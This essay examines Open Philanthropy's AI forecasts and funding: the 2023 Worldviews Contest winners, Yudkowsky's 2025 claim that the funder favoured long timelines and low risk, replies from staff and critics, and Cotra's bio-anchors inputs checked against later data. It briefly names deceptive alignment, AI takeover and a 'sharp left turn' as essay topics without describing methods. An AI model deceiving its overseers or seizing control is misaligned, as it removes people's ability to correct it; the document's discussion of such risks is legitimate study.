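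A panel of Open Philanthropy employees chose the winners. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't write for particular judges. Two thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs about AGI's arrival or the threat from it, and one third on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. The organiser, Jason Schukraft, worried about groupthink and expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic outlook. Open Philanthropy considered outside judges but decided against them.

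The rules also contain the most direct written link between the reports and a decision about money. Open Philanthropy told entrants that its published work on AI, including material by Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Davidson, broadly represented the panel's views. This seems to conflict with its statement a year later that it had no institutional view. The two are compatible if "broadly" allows for a lot of disagreement, and the judges did disagree. Their probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe.

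Even the top of the first range is lower than Cotra's own estimate at the time, since her revised median of 2040 implies a chance of more than 50% by 2043. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because AGI in the contest had to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost, which may be harder than meeting her revised definition of transformative AI. Still, they suggest that some of the judges, who included staff from the global health side of the organisation, had not moved their estimates earlier as she had. On timelines, this gives some support to Yudkowsky's complaint that dissenting within Open Philanthropy was not the same as influencing its decisions.

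There were 135 entries. The winners, announced by Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, were:

| Entry | Author | Prize | Direction of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI and the EMH* | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Later AI, unless financial markets are wrong |
| *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* | Pope | $50,000 | Less reason to expect a sudden jump, and lower risk |
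| *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* | Wheaton | $37,500 | Lower risk |
| *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* | Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Lower risk of extinction than many AI researchers feared |
| *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* | Cohen | $25,000 | Lower risk from one way of training AI |
| *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* | Bates | $25,000 | Lower risk |

Good Ventures' grant record, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), dates the $225,000 in awards to August 2023. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its forecasting tournament report, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own AI worldview.

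### Did only reassuring arguments win?

Yudkowsky claimed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the contest money to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. He thought an institution could appear open to criticism this way while rewarding only criticism it found comfortable.

He is right about the direction, since none of the six winners argued that AI would arrive sooner, or be more dangerous, than the judges believed. The separate prize also went to work more sceptical than Open Philanthropy's own.

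The entry on financial markets needs a small qualification. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reasoned that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates (interest after inflation) would rise. In the simplest version of their model:

real interest rate = impatience + *σ* × expected growth

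*σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to a jump in spending later. With *σ* at 1 and impatience at 1% a year, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong and investors could make a fortune by betting against them.

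Several readers who already distrusted the markets took the second option and kept an early date. One forum commenter thought it was obvious, without any analysis of interest rates, that markets didn't expect AGI. Another thought the prospect of AI might make people more eager to invest, which would lower rates. The three economists noted that their argument works the same way for slow and fast takeoffs.

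In forum comments on the announcement by Open Philanthropy (2023), a reader wondered whether the results meant the organisation was now less worried. Schukraft replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views much. He didn't find it surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk, because the contest was meant to find the best challenges to the judges' views. He had also warned in the announcement that the judges disagreed with some of the conclusions and that another panel might reasonably have chosen other winners.

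His explanation is incomplete. An estimate of 10% or even 45% for AGI by 2043 could be too high or too low, and it has more room to move up than down. An essay arguing for 90% would have challenged every judge on the panel. A forum commenter said one candidate, Marius Hobbhahn's essay on disagreements with Cotra's model that lead to *shorter* timelines, had received too little attention.

The mix of good entries affects how suspicious the result looks. If the judges ignored which way entries argued, the chance of six sceptical winners would have been about 1.6% if half the good entries argued for earlier or more dangerous AI, and about 26% if four in five were sceptical. People who already agreed with Open Philanthropy may have had less reason to enter a contest for changing its mind, and those who thought Open Philanthropy too optimistic may have doubted that it would listen.

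However, the judges did not automatically reward scepticism. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page lists an essay that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, but that essay did not win. One forum commenter was disappointed that five of the six winners had written about risk and only one about timelines, and suspected that the judges had been more interested in risk.

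Some of the winning arguments were also disputed on technical grounds. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates combined survey answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low estimates more influence than an ordinary average does. For example, the ordinary average of 50% and 1% is 25.5%, but this method gives about 9%. One commenter thought the headline figure should have been the ordinary average of 9.7%. Another defended the geometric mean, which has performed well in forecasting, but objected that Bates had treated the stages leading to disaster as independent. If forecasters who think one stage is likely also tend to think the next is likely, treating the stages as independent understates the probability of disaster.

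The contest is reasonable evidence about which outside arguments these judges found useful in 2023, but poor evidence that a preference for reassurance controlled grants. The $300,000 in prizes was less than a thousandth of the $330 million in grants that Campos and Schiff count by that year. The contest also took place after ChatGPT's release, while Yudkowsky's main accusation concerned the years before.

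### The prize for an argument about takeoff

Pope's entry was the only winner that dealt mainly with the takeoff dispute. A *sharp left turn* is a sudden growth in an AI's abilities across many fields that outpaces the methods used to keep it aligned. People who expect one often point to human evolution, as Soares and Yudkowsky did with chimpanzees.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributed the jump in human capabilities to a peculiarity of evolution. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution changes the genome once a generation. In most animals, nearly everything learned in a lifetime is lost at death, but humans began passing some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

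AI developers put most of their computation into a single large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, throwing away the results and making one small change to the design before starting again. Pope therefore saw no wasted resource on that scale that AI could suddenly start using. His mechanism is more specific than Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, and people can check it.

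The first prize made the essay so visible that it prompted a reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, which disputes the essay's biology. Animals already pass on what they learn through teaching and imitation. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. If evolution had a way to pass on learning all along, it is unclear why such a large opportunity went unused. The reply suggests that culture may instead have begun a new kind of search, in which ideas spread and improved across many brains at once. Stumbling on something like that could produce a real discontinuity.

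The objection weakens Pope's claim that evolution is no evidence, because that claim depends on knowing why humans pulled ahead. But it doesn't support the original comparison either, because if the cause of the human jump is unknown, nobody can be confident that AI will repeat it. Pope argued against one reason to expect a jump. He accepted that takeoff might be fast for other reasons, particularly if AI begins to do most AI research, which is the feedback loop in Davidson's model.

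In this small but well-documented case, Open Philanthropy drew attention to one side's argument. A forum commenter worried that readers would trust the winning essays because of the funder's status. Schukraft had asked other researchers not to treat the winners as a guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted. But the reply to Pope shows that a prize can provoke disagreement as well as discourage it.

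### Who paid for the outside forecasts

Yudkowsky made a related accusation, suggesting that a funder could hire *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and get the answer it wanted. His example was a forecast that AI had a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The forecasts apparently came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated dangers to humanity between June and October 2022. Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament, according to Schukraft. In December 2022, it recommended two grants totalling $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute's future work. There is no sign that the forecasters shaped their answers to win such grants, though the organisers may have hoped for them while the tournament was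 running.

A participant in Yudkowsky's discussion corrected the figure. The superforecasters' 5th percentile for an Olympiad gold was 2025, so they gave it at least a 5% chance by then. Christiano's estimate was 8% and Yudkowsky's was 16%.

Their forecasts of training costs make it unlikely that they were copying Open Philanthropy. The table compares the tournament figures quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* with Cotra's 2020 forecast. Her figures after 2025 use the assumptions from the earlier worked example.

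| Year | Superforecasters, 2022 | Cotra's path, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35 million | Not given |
| 2025 | Not given | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $100 million | $5.7 billion |
| 2050 | $300 million | About $510 billion |

The two differ by a factor of 57 by 2030 and about 1,700 by 2050. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy by agreeing with it would have predicted much larger training runs.

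Yudkowsky replied that the superforecasters might have sensed a demand for disagreement in the comfortable direction, the same pattern he saw in the contest. His opponent pointed out that a cynic could just as easily argue that an institution might want outside forecasts more extreme than its own, so that it looked moderate by comparison. Because a theory of hidden incentives could explain either answer, the forecasters' actual answer is little evidence for it. Yudkowsky conceded that he should give more weight to the possibility that superforecasters were honestly worse than Open Philanthropy at forecasting AI.

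Open Philanthropy did pay for another set of forecasts, commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who was also one of its technical advisers. Steinhardt said so after a participant guessed that it hadn't. He thought the money mainly led him to use Hypermind, a forecasting company, instead of its rival Good Judgment. His forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Progress also surprised the AI forecasting specialists he had consulted as a check, so the choice of company can't explain the whole error.

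The participant who guessed wrong had searched Open Philanthropy's published AI grants for Steinhardt's name and his university, and found no matching grant. Steinhardt said Open Philanthropy had probably paid Hypermind directly. The lack of an entry in the grant database is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't fund a project.

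## What staff, grantees and critics say about influence on funding

People involved in the grants can describe what applicants thought they had to say to get money and what staff privately believed when they approved it, neither of which appears in grant records. But memory is selective, and many of them have a reputation to protect. Most of the public testimony comes from the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which Yudkowsky posted on 20 December 2025. People had been asking him privately for his criticisms of effective altruism, and he felt guilty about giving answers that effective altruists had never had a chance to rebut. So he stated the belief behind those criticisms and asked insiders for evidence against it.

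### What Yudkowsky alleged

He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in general, especially those in Oxford, had bad timelines and bad estimates of the chance that superintelligent AI would ruin humanity. By his account, their median was more than 30 years until AGI, and they put the chance of ruin below 10%. He thought they had reached these views by invalid reasoning, that the views controlled funding, and that the organisations had promoted them at the expense of "saner beliefs".

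The accusation doesn't include takeoff speed. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff may think ruin is less likely, because people can learn from weaker systems first. But an organisation could hold both views Yudkowsky attacked without having an opinion about takeoff.

He cited Cotra's 2020 report as an example of a bad timeline and Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, as an example of a bad risk estimate. He said Carlsmith's report reached its figure of about 5% through a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", which means splitting an event into several stages that must all happen, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a misleadingly small number. Six stages at 60% each give less than 5%, while six at 80% give 26% and six at 90% give 53%, so rating every stage somewhat too low makes the result much too low.

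Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. A critic therefore has to show which of Carlsmith's probabilities are too low, but in his post Yudkowsky only asserts that the mistake is blatant. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory that Open Philanthropy has funded, did give Yudkowsky some support on the result, saying he had thought the paper's low estimate was silly at the time. He added that most of the people working on Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants had higher estimates than Carlsmith's.

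The most direct evidence in the post is a conversation Yudkowsky recalled. He said Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the organisation's view, that this sort of worldview would control MIRI's chances of getting money, and that MIRI should therefore address its case to those premises. He didn't name the staff or give a date. Because they mentioned Carlsmith's work, the conversation probably took place around 2021 or later, after Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant to MIRI. Karnofsky and Shlegeris did not address the conversation in their replies.

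He also said he would change his mind if someone showed that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had real power over substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Letting staff disagree in discussion was not enough. He counted only opinions from before ChatGPT. In the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he theorized that Open Philanthropy's staff had arrived at whatever opinions earned them the fewest contemptuous looks from people they cared about. He said ChatGPT had changed which opinions earned those looks, so later opinions couldn't be used to test the theory.

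In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Owen Cotton-Barratt said Yudkowsky had overstated how far other people's beliefs differed from his but was right about the direction of the difference. He saw the reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public. He said it was "kinda" a confounding factor that their authors worked for a big funder, but this mattered less to him than that anyone was doing the work. Yudkowsky agreed that the authors were earnest, but thought it a tragedy that they didn't realise how hard it is to stop the wish to please funders and friends from influencing beliefs about timelines.

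### A long median and money for short timelines

Karnofsky confirmed much of what Yudkowsky had said about timelines. His 2021 essay gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, and he said he had held roughly that view for several years before. This is ten years later than Cotra's rounded median, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI later. By December 2025 Karnofsky gave it more than 50% by 2036, and even by about 2031. He accepted that his old figures might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change was. There is little reason to doubt these admissions, since they reflect poorly on his own record.

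Over the same years that Karnofsky moved towards Yudkowsky's view on timelines, he moved away from it on risk. In August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Yudkowsky objected that "takeover" might include good outcomes, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and has often criticised Open Philanthropy, took it to mean something catastrophic. Karnofsky endorsed Habryka's account of his past view and said that the top of his range would now be lower, perhaps around 50%.

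Open Philanthropy grantmaker lukeprog gave a still higher estimate. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that his own reading of the arguments since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He works on grants for AI governance and policy, so he comes close to what Yudkowsky asked for, a person with influence over money who thought the danger was high. But he is a weaker example because he published this account years afterwards and said his overall view was more agnostic once he took other people's opinions into account.

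Karnofsky's main defence was that a funder can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts. He compared himself to a financial trader, who has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge but doesn't need to forecast its price precisely. He thought a chance of 10% to 50% by 2036 was already enough to justify urgent action. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time working out what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

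Shlegeris's impression was that Open Philanthropy aimed most of its AI safety funding at scenarios where AI came within 30 years and the risk was above 10%. Many staff believed both of these were true, and many also thought a grant could do more good in those scenarios. He thought the organisation's safety work would have looked completely different if it had done whatever was best on the assumption that AI was distant and fairly safe.

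An invented example shows how this could happen in an organisation whose median forecast puts AI's arrival far in the future. Suppose a funder gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years and an 80% chance of arriving later, and thinks a grant would do ten times as much good if AI comes early. The early case contributes 2 units of expected benefit (0.2 × 10) and the later case contributes 0.8 (0.8 × 1). About 70% of the expected benefit comes from an outcome the funder considers unlikely, so the funder's median forecast is a poor guide to where the money will go.

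Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence and rejected it. He imagined a ship that has hit an iceberg. As he urges the passengers into lifeboats, a man in an expensive suit announces that, in his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within a week. Even if the man then recommends some precautions, he may have persuaded people to stay on board. Shlegeris replied that the comparison omitted the fact that the man in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

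They were partly arguing about different things, since Shlegeris's evidence concerns what the money was for and the ship example concerns what the public heard. Shlegeris has the better case about the money, although he cited only Karnofsky's 2016 essay and admitted that he had offered no evidence for the half of his claim about risk. Someone with access to the grant files could check his claim if they sorted the grants by the circumstances in which they were meant to help.

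A third reply came from a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley while Open Philanthropy funded it. He said he knew something of the organisation's views beyond what was public. He thought it was reasonable to attribute to it, in about 2020, a median of roughly 30 years and a roughly 10% chance of ruin, which is close to Yudkowsky's description. But he denied, for the same reason as Shlegeris, that these beliefs made much difference to grants for technical research. He also denied that Open Philanthropy set out to promote them. He said he didn't know whether it had turned down projects to warn the public, though he didn't remember many that were ready for funding in 2020.

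Open Philanthropy's statements that it had no institutional view are hard to accept when it comes to timelines, because its former head and a former grantee both gave figures close to those Yudkowsky named. But an institutional view in this sense is only a summary of what people tended to think, and none of the three men described a rule tying grants to it.

### The reports that staff had before ChatGPT

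The date of Davidson's takeoff report matters because of Yudkowsky's cut-off. The report came out two months after ChatGPT and described a fast takeoff with earlier dates than Cotra's. A cynic might suspect Open Philanthropy of holding it back until such views became respectable.

The person who worked on the model's engineering had seen a working version in December 2021, and said Davidson spent the next year adding features, checking the results and answering comments. By this account, the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. The former CHAI researcher added that a large, badly run institution would have had to notice the change in opinion, revise its strategy, tell its staff, find the suppressed report, polish it and get it through its communications department, and he didn't believe it could do all this in two months.

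Both replies make suppression unlikely, but they don't meet Yudkowsky's test, because finishing a report doesn't give anyone control over grants and the publicity came after his cut-off. They also provide the discussion's clearest evidence about takeoff. Before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy was paying a staff member to model how AI could go from modestly useful to superhuman in a few years.

### Oxford in 2017 and a private talk in 2018

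Yudkowsky had included Oxford in his accusation, and the philosopher Toby Ord had records from the time. In 2017 Ord ran an exercise in which well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew probability curves for when AGI would arrive, without seeing each other's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of the eight were within 17 years of the exercise.

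Ord's figures are better evidence than anyone's memory, and they refute the claim that Oxford as a whole had timelines of more than 30 years. But they cover only eight people and leave out the institute's director, Nick Bostrom. They also don't answer Yudkowsky's criticism of risk estimates. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, which is within the range that Yudkowsky called too low.

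William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, said his own timelines had been wrong and that nobody should treat him as representative of Oxford. He remembered 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when a couple of leading safety researchers began to argue that AGI was five years away. Many other people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected it in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report.

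A commenter recalled a confidential talk from the following year that fits this account. The hosts, about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers, wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that other people would hear that AI was important, miss that it was dangerous, and rush to build it. The commenter thought this secrecy explained a good deal about what Open Philanthropy believed and what it signalled.

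Nobody can check this story, since the commenter withheld the names and details. If it is true, the advisers didn't share the long timelines that Yudkowsky attributed to the organisation, but the public heard a more relaxed message than they believed, which was part of his complaint. The reason would have been caution about a race rather than fear of looking foolish. Another commenter wished that people would publish a hash, a short code computed from a text, of any belief they had to keep secret. This would let them prove later what they had written without revealing it at the time, but no such record exists for the 2018 talk.

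### The argument of 2026

In 2026 a second argument began over whether people connected with Open Philanthropy had been honest about the danger of AI. Rob Bensinger, who has worked for MIRI, put the chance that effective altruism had helped with AI risk at only about 55%. In explaining why, he said that the Anthropic head Dario Amodei and a cluster of "Open-Phil-ish" people dismissed arguments about future systems as speculation and played down their worries to protect their influence. Scott Alexander replied that these people had stated their concerns openly, and he accused MIRI and its allies of undermining everyone else's safety work.

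Shlegeris thought Bensinger and Yudkowsky were both confused. He guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours talking to Open Philanthropy's people about these subjects, and called Yudkowsky similarly ignorant about who believed what. He put Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, and distinguished him from a group including Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, whose estimates were generally higher. He said he had never felt pressure from that group to play down his own concerns.

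Both men then withdrew part of what they had said. Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he intended and for lumping different people together. He accepted that many past and present staff had reasonable opinions. He stood by his broader criticism of the movement's culture but was unsure how to divide the blame among Open Philanthropy, Oxford, and MIRI's own circle. Alexander took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had treated remarks by several of MIRI's communications staff as official policy, and Yudkowsky had told him they weren't.

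Habryka defended a narrower version of Bensinger's complaint. He said he had underestimated how many people just below the top had reasonable views, but that their views had surprisingly little effect on what became a strategic priority. This is a serious reply to Shlegeris, because evidence about what researchers at Open Philanthropy believed doesn't show what its leaders and donors decided. The reply would be stronger if Habryka had named a decision in which the leaders overruled the researchers.

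He also remembered Cotra saying things a few years earlier that were closer to Bensinger's description. Another participant couldn't recall any such statements and had a chatbot search her writings, but the search found little beyond her usual caveats. Habryka was about 75% sure that examples existed in writing, as opposed to private conversations or documents, but thought it would take too long to find them.

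None of this was about the speed of takeoff, and little of it was about grants. It is mainly useful for judging how reliable the sources are. Two well-connected people made confident statements about what a rival group believed or intended, and each had to retract some of them after people with more direct knowledge objected. Yudkowsky's inferences about motives inside Open Philanthropy deserve similar caution, particularly because he called himself an outsider who hadn't engaged much. Shlegeris is better informed, but he runs an organisation that benefited from the funder he was defending.

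### Did the funder select people who agreed with it?

A funder can change the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers apply for money, 50 from each side of a dispute, and the funder supports 40% of the applicants it agrees with and 20% of the others. It then funds 20 people on its own side and 10 on the other. If those who get no money leave the field, the funder's side has a two-to-one majority.

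Yudkowsky's account of what staff told MIRI is the best testimony for this kind of influence on funding, but his organisation wanted the money. The account shows only that staff said a worldview would affect MIRI's chances, not how much it did.

Some testimony also suggests that Open Philanthropy did not apply a strict filter. According to lukeprog, the staff who worked on AI often disagreed about which grants were good enough to recommend, and Open Philanthropy never decided by majority vote. A critic replied that, until late 2023, staff had told him it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them thought much better than average. The two accounts conflict, but neither describes a test of what applicants believed. Open Philanthropy also became a major funder of an institute where, according to Ord's records, most of the people he surveyed had much shorter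 timelines than those Cotra later published.

Donors could also influence which work was funded. The grantmaker acknowledged that Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money, had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said his team found other donors for such work and was short of promising projects, not money. His critic thought Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting those projects. If so, the lack of good applications would be a result of the policy and couldn't be used to defend it.

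Another critic listed 13 people who had shaped thinking about AI safety or the rationalist community around it, and thought that none of them could still get funding from Open Philanthropy. The critic believed the funder wanted people who posed no risk to its public image. The list is one person's guess, but it includes Hanson and Yudkowsky, who began the takeoff dispute on opposite sides, and Carlsmith, whose report Yudkowsky used as evidence of the funder's bias. If the critic is right about all three, Open Philanthropy was selecting for something other than gradualism.

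A set of rejected applications, with each applicant's views at the time and the reasons for the decision, would settle the matter. Open Philanthropy has published its grants but no comparable record of the applications it rejected.

### Did grantees adjust their views?

Yudkowsky thought researchers also knew, at least implicitly, "where their bread is buttered". He expected papers to do more harm than good when funders told applicants that disaster was distant and unlikely but worth a few papers just in case. A reader asked how earnest researchers could produce harmful work merely because their funders had the wrong attitude. Yudkowsky answered that the causes were both who got funded and what they felt able to say, and that he had no estimate of how much each contributed.

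The former CHAI researcher once asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for their opinion on a question. The staff member declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. He found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to be swayed.

His story and Yudkowsky's seem to conflict, since staff hide their opinions in one and explain which opinions mattered in the other. They could both be accurate, because they may involve different people in different years, and staff could hardly keep the contents of two long reports secret from MIRI after publishing them. An applicant asked to address a premise also doesn't have to accept it, and can explain why the project makes sense if the premise is right.

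The refusal to answer shows that at least one employee took the problem seriously, but not that the precaution worked, since anyone who wanted to know what Open Philanthropy thought could read Cotra's draft. Grantees also can't reliably report whether they conformed, because people who gradually adopt a convenient opinion usually feel they were persuaded. The CHAI researcher conceded that some people may have conformed anyway.

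Anonymous surveys of researchers before and after they applied for grants would be better evidence. If applicants shifted towards the funder's published views and people with other sources of income did not, that would support Yudkowsky's view. Nobody in the discussion cited such a survey. Yudkowsky's one specific example of forecasters giving a funder the answer it wanted relied on a figure that another participant corrected.

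### Deference without money

People may also have adopted Open Philanthropy's views because they admired the people who held them. The former CHAI researcher agreed that some communities deferred heavily to the organisation, but guessed that this came more from its staff's reputation as good thinkers than from their control of funding. He saw the same deference to Yudkowsky among some rationalists, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

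Deference can make a single report look like a consensus, even if nobody lies or responds to money. In a hypothetical example, one person's report puts a risk at 10%, and four readers who would each have said 50% on their own move halfway towards it, to 30%. A newcomer who asks all five people hears an average of 26%, although their independent judgements would have averaged 42%. The newcomer may then defer to the lower figure and pass it on.

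The grantmaker's description of his own opinions shows a mild form of this. His own reading of the arguments was alarming, but his overall view was less so because he partly deferred to other people. That can be reasonable, because other people may know something he doesn't. It becomes a problem when those people have also been deferring to someone else.

Money and reputation are hard to separate in Open Philanthropy's case. Cotra's report was persuasive partly because of her ability, but a rich employer gave her more than a year to write it, and readers knew that its conclusions might affect grants. The researcher who attributed the deference to reputation had himself received the funder's money, and Yudkowsky blames the funder's prestige for his own side's lack of influence, so neither is neutral. An equally careful report from people with no money to give would be a useful comparison.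 Kokotajlo's early essays come closest, but they were short posts by one writer, so they can't show whether a long report without a funder behind it would have been ignored.

Some of the pressure was towards earlier dates. Cotra had described friends and critics pushing her to shorten her timelines. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's theory that staff believed whatever earned the fewest disapproving looks, unless the looks that mattered most came from people outside her circle.

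### Did prestige drown out the dissenters?

This is Yudkowsky's broadest claim, and it depends on what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had never existed. He suspected its defenders imagined that even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously, but he wasn't convinced. He thought nothing changed until ChatGPT appeared, after which the influence of Open Philanthropy's opinions did serious harm. Shlegeris replied that making people take MIRI seriously was never one of Open Philanthropy's main aims.

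Yudkowsky said that his 2021 critique of Cotra had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy, as he had expected, and that he made no further effort because he considered the organisation beyond repair. Karnofsky had published a long reply within a month, so the critique did get a hearing, but that doesn't show it influenced decisions. Because Yudkowsky stopped trying, it is harder to tell whether further argument would have worked.

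Yudkowsky seems to have sometimes underestimated his audience. In the same discussion, he said he had disliked the title *AI 2027* but hadn't objected because he expected to be ignored. One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if he had complained. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error.

At least one Open Philanthropy grantmaker wanted the dissenters to speak up. He wrote that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should make their arguments "loudly and repeatedly", because he thought a lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. He wrote this after ChatGPT's release, so by Yudkowsky's rule it isn't evidence about the earlier years.

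The discussion includes no testimony from the people whom prestige is supposed to have misled. No official or laboratory executive said there that they had set MIRI's warnings aside because a respected funder's experts were calmer. There is even less evidence about takeoff. Nobody in the discussion described giving up the discontinuous view, or keeping quiet about it, because of Open Philanthropy's money or reputation.

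## How the forecasts compare with AI progress from 2020 to 2026

By September 2026, six years after Cotra's draft, later measurements could test most of her inputs, though not her final date. Davidson's takeoff forecast is harder to score because the period it covers had barely begun by then, if at all.

### Cotra's inputs against later measurements

| Input | Cotra's 2020 forecast | Later measurement | Verdict |
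|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025 | Too high by a factor of about 2.5 |
| Compute used in that run | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 | Probably right to within a factor of four |
| Compute per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 | More than 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by 2023 | Too low by a factor of at least nine |
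| Yearly gain in compute per dollar | 1.32-fold | 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold | Slightly too slow |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.26-fold to 1.41-fold | About 3-fold | Much too slow |

The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which are outside estimates, suggest that Cotra's spending forecast was good, although it looked poor for a while. In 2022 she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 had become a little less likely because a market downturn had hit technology companies. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the most expensive run up to then was still less than a tenth of Cotra's figure.

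Her forecast of a billion dollars covers only the final training run, and she expected a whole project to cost two to ten times as much. OpenAI reportedly spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, so her figure would be far too low as a forecast of a company's total spending.

Cotra's error on hardware prices came mostly from her starting point. She had used the public rental price of a V100, an older Nvidia chip. In 2022 she noted that the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful, that big companies paid a half to a third of the public price, and that developers now used about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. With these corrections, a dollar buys 6 to 14 times as much computation. Her new forecast for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which Epoch AI's estimate had passed by 2023. But at the price she forecast, GPT-4.5's $400 million would have bought 1.5 ×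 10²⁷ FLOP, which is probably more than the run used. Real training runs may have costs that the estimate leaves out, in which case her original figure was less wrong than the table suggests.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse than Cotra on spending and hardware, despite having two more years of data. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had already spent more than that by 2023. When Hadshar put their inputs into Cotra's model, its median moved from about 2050, which was already later than many people now expect, to about 2090.

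They came closer on algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years for the compute requirement, although their question covered only image recognition. Cotra's halving time of two to three years means that algorithms improve by 26% to 41% a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is a threefold improvement a year, which halves the requirement about every seven and a half months. Over five years, algorithms would improve fourfold at the middle of Cotra's range and 243-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

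Epoch AI's rate is uncertain. Its December 2022 estimate was lower, a halving every nine months, or about 100-fold over five years, but even that is far above Cotra's range. Measured progress also depends on the task, and can differ tenfold between tasks where researchers have already found the easy improvements and tasks where they haven't.

### Why the dates came out late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander attributed most of the error to Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Her main source measured how much less compute researchers needed each year to match AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. Alexander thinks matching AlexNet was easy by the standards of frontier AI, which had more room for improvement. Cotra then reduced the rate to allow for slower progress on a transformative system, and warned that there was "massive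 room for judgment" in this adjustment.

The earlier worked example shows how much each decision affected the forecast. It uses the medium-horizon anchor's median requirement, puts no ceiling on algorithmic gains, and varies only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis for the rate | Year the training run becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32-fold | Middle of Cotra's range | 2044 |
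| 1.68-fold | The AlexNet study without her adjustment | 2038 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's later estimate | 2032 |

Her adjustment accounts for about six years of the difference, and the study accounts for another six. But the 2032 date requires algorithms to keep tripling in efficiency until they are more than 700,000 times as efficient as those of 2020, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

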